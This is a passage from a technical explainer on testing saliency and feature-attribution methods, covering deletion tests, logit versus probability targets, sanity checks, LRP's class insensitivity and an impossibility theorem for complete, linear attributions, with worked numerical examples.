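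A test on one measure can also make a map look worse than it is. Wang and Wang show a photograph to which their classifier gave "black-footed albatross" a probability of 0.221 and "northern fulmar" 0.731. When they blurred the pixels that Grad-CAM had marked as evidence against the albatross, its probability fell to 0.013 instead of rising. When they used weighted contrast to choose the pixels, it rose to 0.835. But the Grad-CAM map explained the albatross *logit*, not its probability, and they don't report how the logit changed. The blurring may have lowered both birds' logits, or it may have raised both, the fulmar's by more. Only measuring the albatross logit could show whether the map was wrong about it.

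Users can run into this mismatch unintentionally. Wang and Wang describe integrated gradients as a method for explaining probabilities, but they point out that popular attribution software often applies it to logits because PyTorch classifiers usually end there.

### Deletion scored by logits as a density ratio

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that logits are a bad measure for deletion tests, for the same reason that they are a bad target. In their implicit density model, $p(x\mid i)$ is proportional to $e^{z_i(x)}$, and the constant of proportionality cancels when we compare an altered input $x + v$ with the original:

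$$\log\frac{p(x+v\mid i)}{p(x\mid i)} = z_i(x+v) - z_i(x).$$

A deletion test on logits measures exactly the right-hand side, so it shows how much less typical of its class the input becomes under the implicit density. In the running example, removing $a$ makes the input about 20 times less typical of class 1, while removing $b$ makes it only 2.7 times less typical, even though $b$ matters more to the classification.

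Adding $-3a$ to every logit, as before, also changes the winner of the test. With $z_1 = b$, the area is 0.75 for the order $a$, $b$ and 0.25 for the order $b$, $a$.

Srinivas and Fleuret apply the same interpretation to methods that search for pixels whose removal hardly changes the logit. They argue that these methods end up with images of high implicit density. They recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy instead of logits, and cite the comparison by Ancona and colleagues as one that used logits. Srinivas and Fleuret's standard network assigned noisy images a higher density than real ones, so replacing pixels with random values could even raise a logit while destroying the evidence for the class.

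The advice solves the shift problem, but neither accuracy nor probability is a neutral test. Accuracy depends on which logit is largest, and so on differences between logits. In the running example, class 1 still leads after $a$ is removed but only ties with class 2 after $b$ is removed, so accuracy favors the attribution of $p_1$. Probability saturates, so the first removals can barely change it. A class at 0.999 can lose 4 from its log-odds and still have a probability of about 0.95. Plotting the log-odds avoids both the shift and the saturation, and seems the better default when the question is about one class.

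### Removal that creates unnatural inputs

Sundararajan and colleagues object that a score may fall only because altered inputs are unlike the training data. This objection applies whatever the tester measures. One remedy, used by the ROAR benchmark, is to retrain the model on inputs with the same features removed. Yang and colleagues object that the test then measures a different model from the one the attribution explained. They also warn that the pattern of removed pixels can itself carry information about the class. For example, removing a bird-shaped region leaves a hole with the outline of a bird.

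Damage from removing features can affect one target and not another. If a grey patch lowers all the logits by the same large amount, the probabilities don't change. If the patch leaves the model unsure of everything, the predicted class's probability falls wherever the patch is. Comparing against random removal of the same number of features helps with both problems, although removing scattered pixels can do a different kind of damage from removing one solid block.

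Repeating a test with several replacements shows whether the result depends on the replacement. Eriksson and colleagues tried blurring, zeros and the average colour. For the second most likely bird, the share after keeping Grad-CAM's supporting pixels varied by less than 0.01 across the three replacements, whichever target Grad-CAM explained. The three methods also kept their reversed order with every replacement. In the language-model tests of Liu and colleagues, however, changing the replacement changed the winner for one model. The bird test is also limited to maps with both positive and negative regions, so Eriksson and colleagues had to leave out FullGrad, whose maps in their version were negative everywhere.

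#### Embedding shift

Without labels there is no class probability to plot, so Crabbé and van der Schaar measured how far the embedding moves when a set $S$ of features disappears:

$$\text{shift}(S) = \|f(x) - f(x\text{ without }S)\|.$$

Adding a constant to every embedding doesn't change the measure, because the constant cancels. It does change the inner product that label-free importance explains, so this test can catch a fault that a test on the inner product would miss. In the earlier example with $(0, -10, 0)$ added to the embedding, label-free importance was $(-12, 12)$, which ranks $b$ first. A deletion test on the inner product gives the same ranking, since removing $b$ lowers the inner product from 80 to 68 and removing $a$ raises it to 92. But the embedding still moves by 4.24 without $a$ and by 1.41 without $b$, so the shift test ranks $a$ first.

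But embedding shift is also a choice of target. Stretching the embedding tenfold along the direction $(1, -1, 0)$ raises the distance for $b$ to 14.1 and leaves the distance for $a$ at 4.24. A later linear layer could undo the stretch and return the same outputs. A large shift therefore doesn't show that anything computed from the embedding changed. If the embedding feeds a known task, the output of that task is more useful to measure.

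### Does the map depend on the model or the target at all?

Some tests require no feature removal and check a much weaker condition than accuracy. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that looks the same afterwards can't be describing what the network learned. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation, and from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, changed very little when the upper layers were random.

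Multiplying a gradient by the input can hide a change in how the gradient ranks the features. At the input $(10, 1)$, the gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ rank the two features in opposite orders, but their products with the input, $(30, 1)$ and $(10, 3)$, rank them in the same order. In photographs, the outline of the object can remain visible for the same reason. Similar-looking maps are therefore weaker evidence against a product than against a plain gradient.

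Passing the test proves little, since a map of random noise would pass too. Yang and colleagues add that randomising the weights changes the function under study. This matters if the test is meant to rank methods by how well they describe the trained network, but much less if it is only meant to detect methods that ignore the network.

#### Changing the class

Changing the target is an easier check because it doesn't alter the network. The user compares the map for the predicted class with the map for an unrelated class. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) examined methods that replace the ordinary backward pass with other propagation rules. For nearly all of these methods, including Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP, the maps hardly depended on the network's later layers, which separate the classes. The exception was DeepLIFT, which propagates differences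 from a reference input.

The reason is that many of these rules, in effect, multiply the scores by a matrix without negative entries at each layer. Products of such matrices soon point in nearly the same direction whatever the starting vector. Suppose that three layers each multiply the scores by

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from class 1, the scores go from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, $(5, 3)$ and $(13, 8)$. Starting from class 2, they go from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$, $(3, 2)$ and $(8, 5)$. Rescaled to sum to one, the results are $(0.619, 0.381)$ and $(0.615, 0.385)$, so viewers could not tell the two heat maps apart. If the two off-diagonal entries were $-1$ instead, the results would be $(13, -8)$ and $(-8, 5)$, whose corresponding entries have opposite signs. The classes therefore look alike here because the negative weights were lost.

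This probably explains why the LRP maps covered both the zebra and the elephant whichever class the user chose. It is also a reason for some caution in repairing such maps by subtraction. The two rescaled results above differ by only 0.004 per feature, but that difference would look like a clear contrast once rescaled for display. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, which proposed the subtraction for LRP, notes that the resulting maps always differ between classes but aren't necessarily meaningful for every class.

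A map can also be correct if it stays the same when the target changes. The logits for two similar bird classes may both depend on the bird's whole body, in which case correct maps for the two would look alike. The check is most informative when the evidence for each class lies in a different place, such as when two different animals stand apart in one photograph.

### An impossibility theorem

Even an attribution that passes all these tests may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near the explicand.

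A model with one feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the explicand 1, and compare two possible targets:

- Target A equals the feature, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1 and keeps rising.
- Target B rises from 0 to 1.5 at 0.9, then falls with a slope of −5, passing through 1 at the explicand.

Targets A and B both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the explicand, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly larger value of the feature would raise the output. The answer is yes for A and no for B, but the attributions are identical. If the user answers "yes" with probability $q$ on seeing a score of 1, the answer is right with probability $q$ for A and $1-q$ for B. These probabilities sum to one for every $q$, as they would if the user never saw the attribution. Linearity extends the argument to several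 features, since one can build a model by adding one-feature functions and attribute each separately. For SHAP, which uses an average over the data in place of the baseline, one can change B's values away from the explicand until the averages match.

Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem requires two conditions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough for behaviour near the explicand to vary independently of behaviour elsewhere, which Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily satisfy. Second, the question must concern that nearby behaviour, such as what change would get a loan application approved. In a linear model, nearby behaviour can't vary independently of behaviour elsewhere, and the attribution $(3, 1)$ for $z_1$ gives the slopes exactly. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. A gradient gives the right slope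 for both A and B, though it would miss a feature whose effect has levelled off.

A defender of integrated gradients or SHAP can reply that the theorem describes the worst case. It shows that the attribution alone can't rule out target B, but it doesn't show that trained networks usually behave like B. Target B needs a sharp bend. The bound by Taimeskhanov and Garreau supports the reply for smooth functions of a few features, but not for images.

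One can also defend the score of 1 as a correct measure of the effect of removing the feature. Removal lowers both targets by 1, so a deletion test would rightly approve both attributions. But someone applying for a loan wants to know the effect of a small increase, which the score doesn't measure. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating the task concretely. After that, running the model on altered inputs can outperform many more elaborate attribution methods. For targets A and B, one extra run with a slightly larger value of the feature is enough to show the effect of a small increase.
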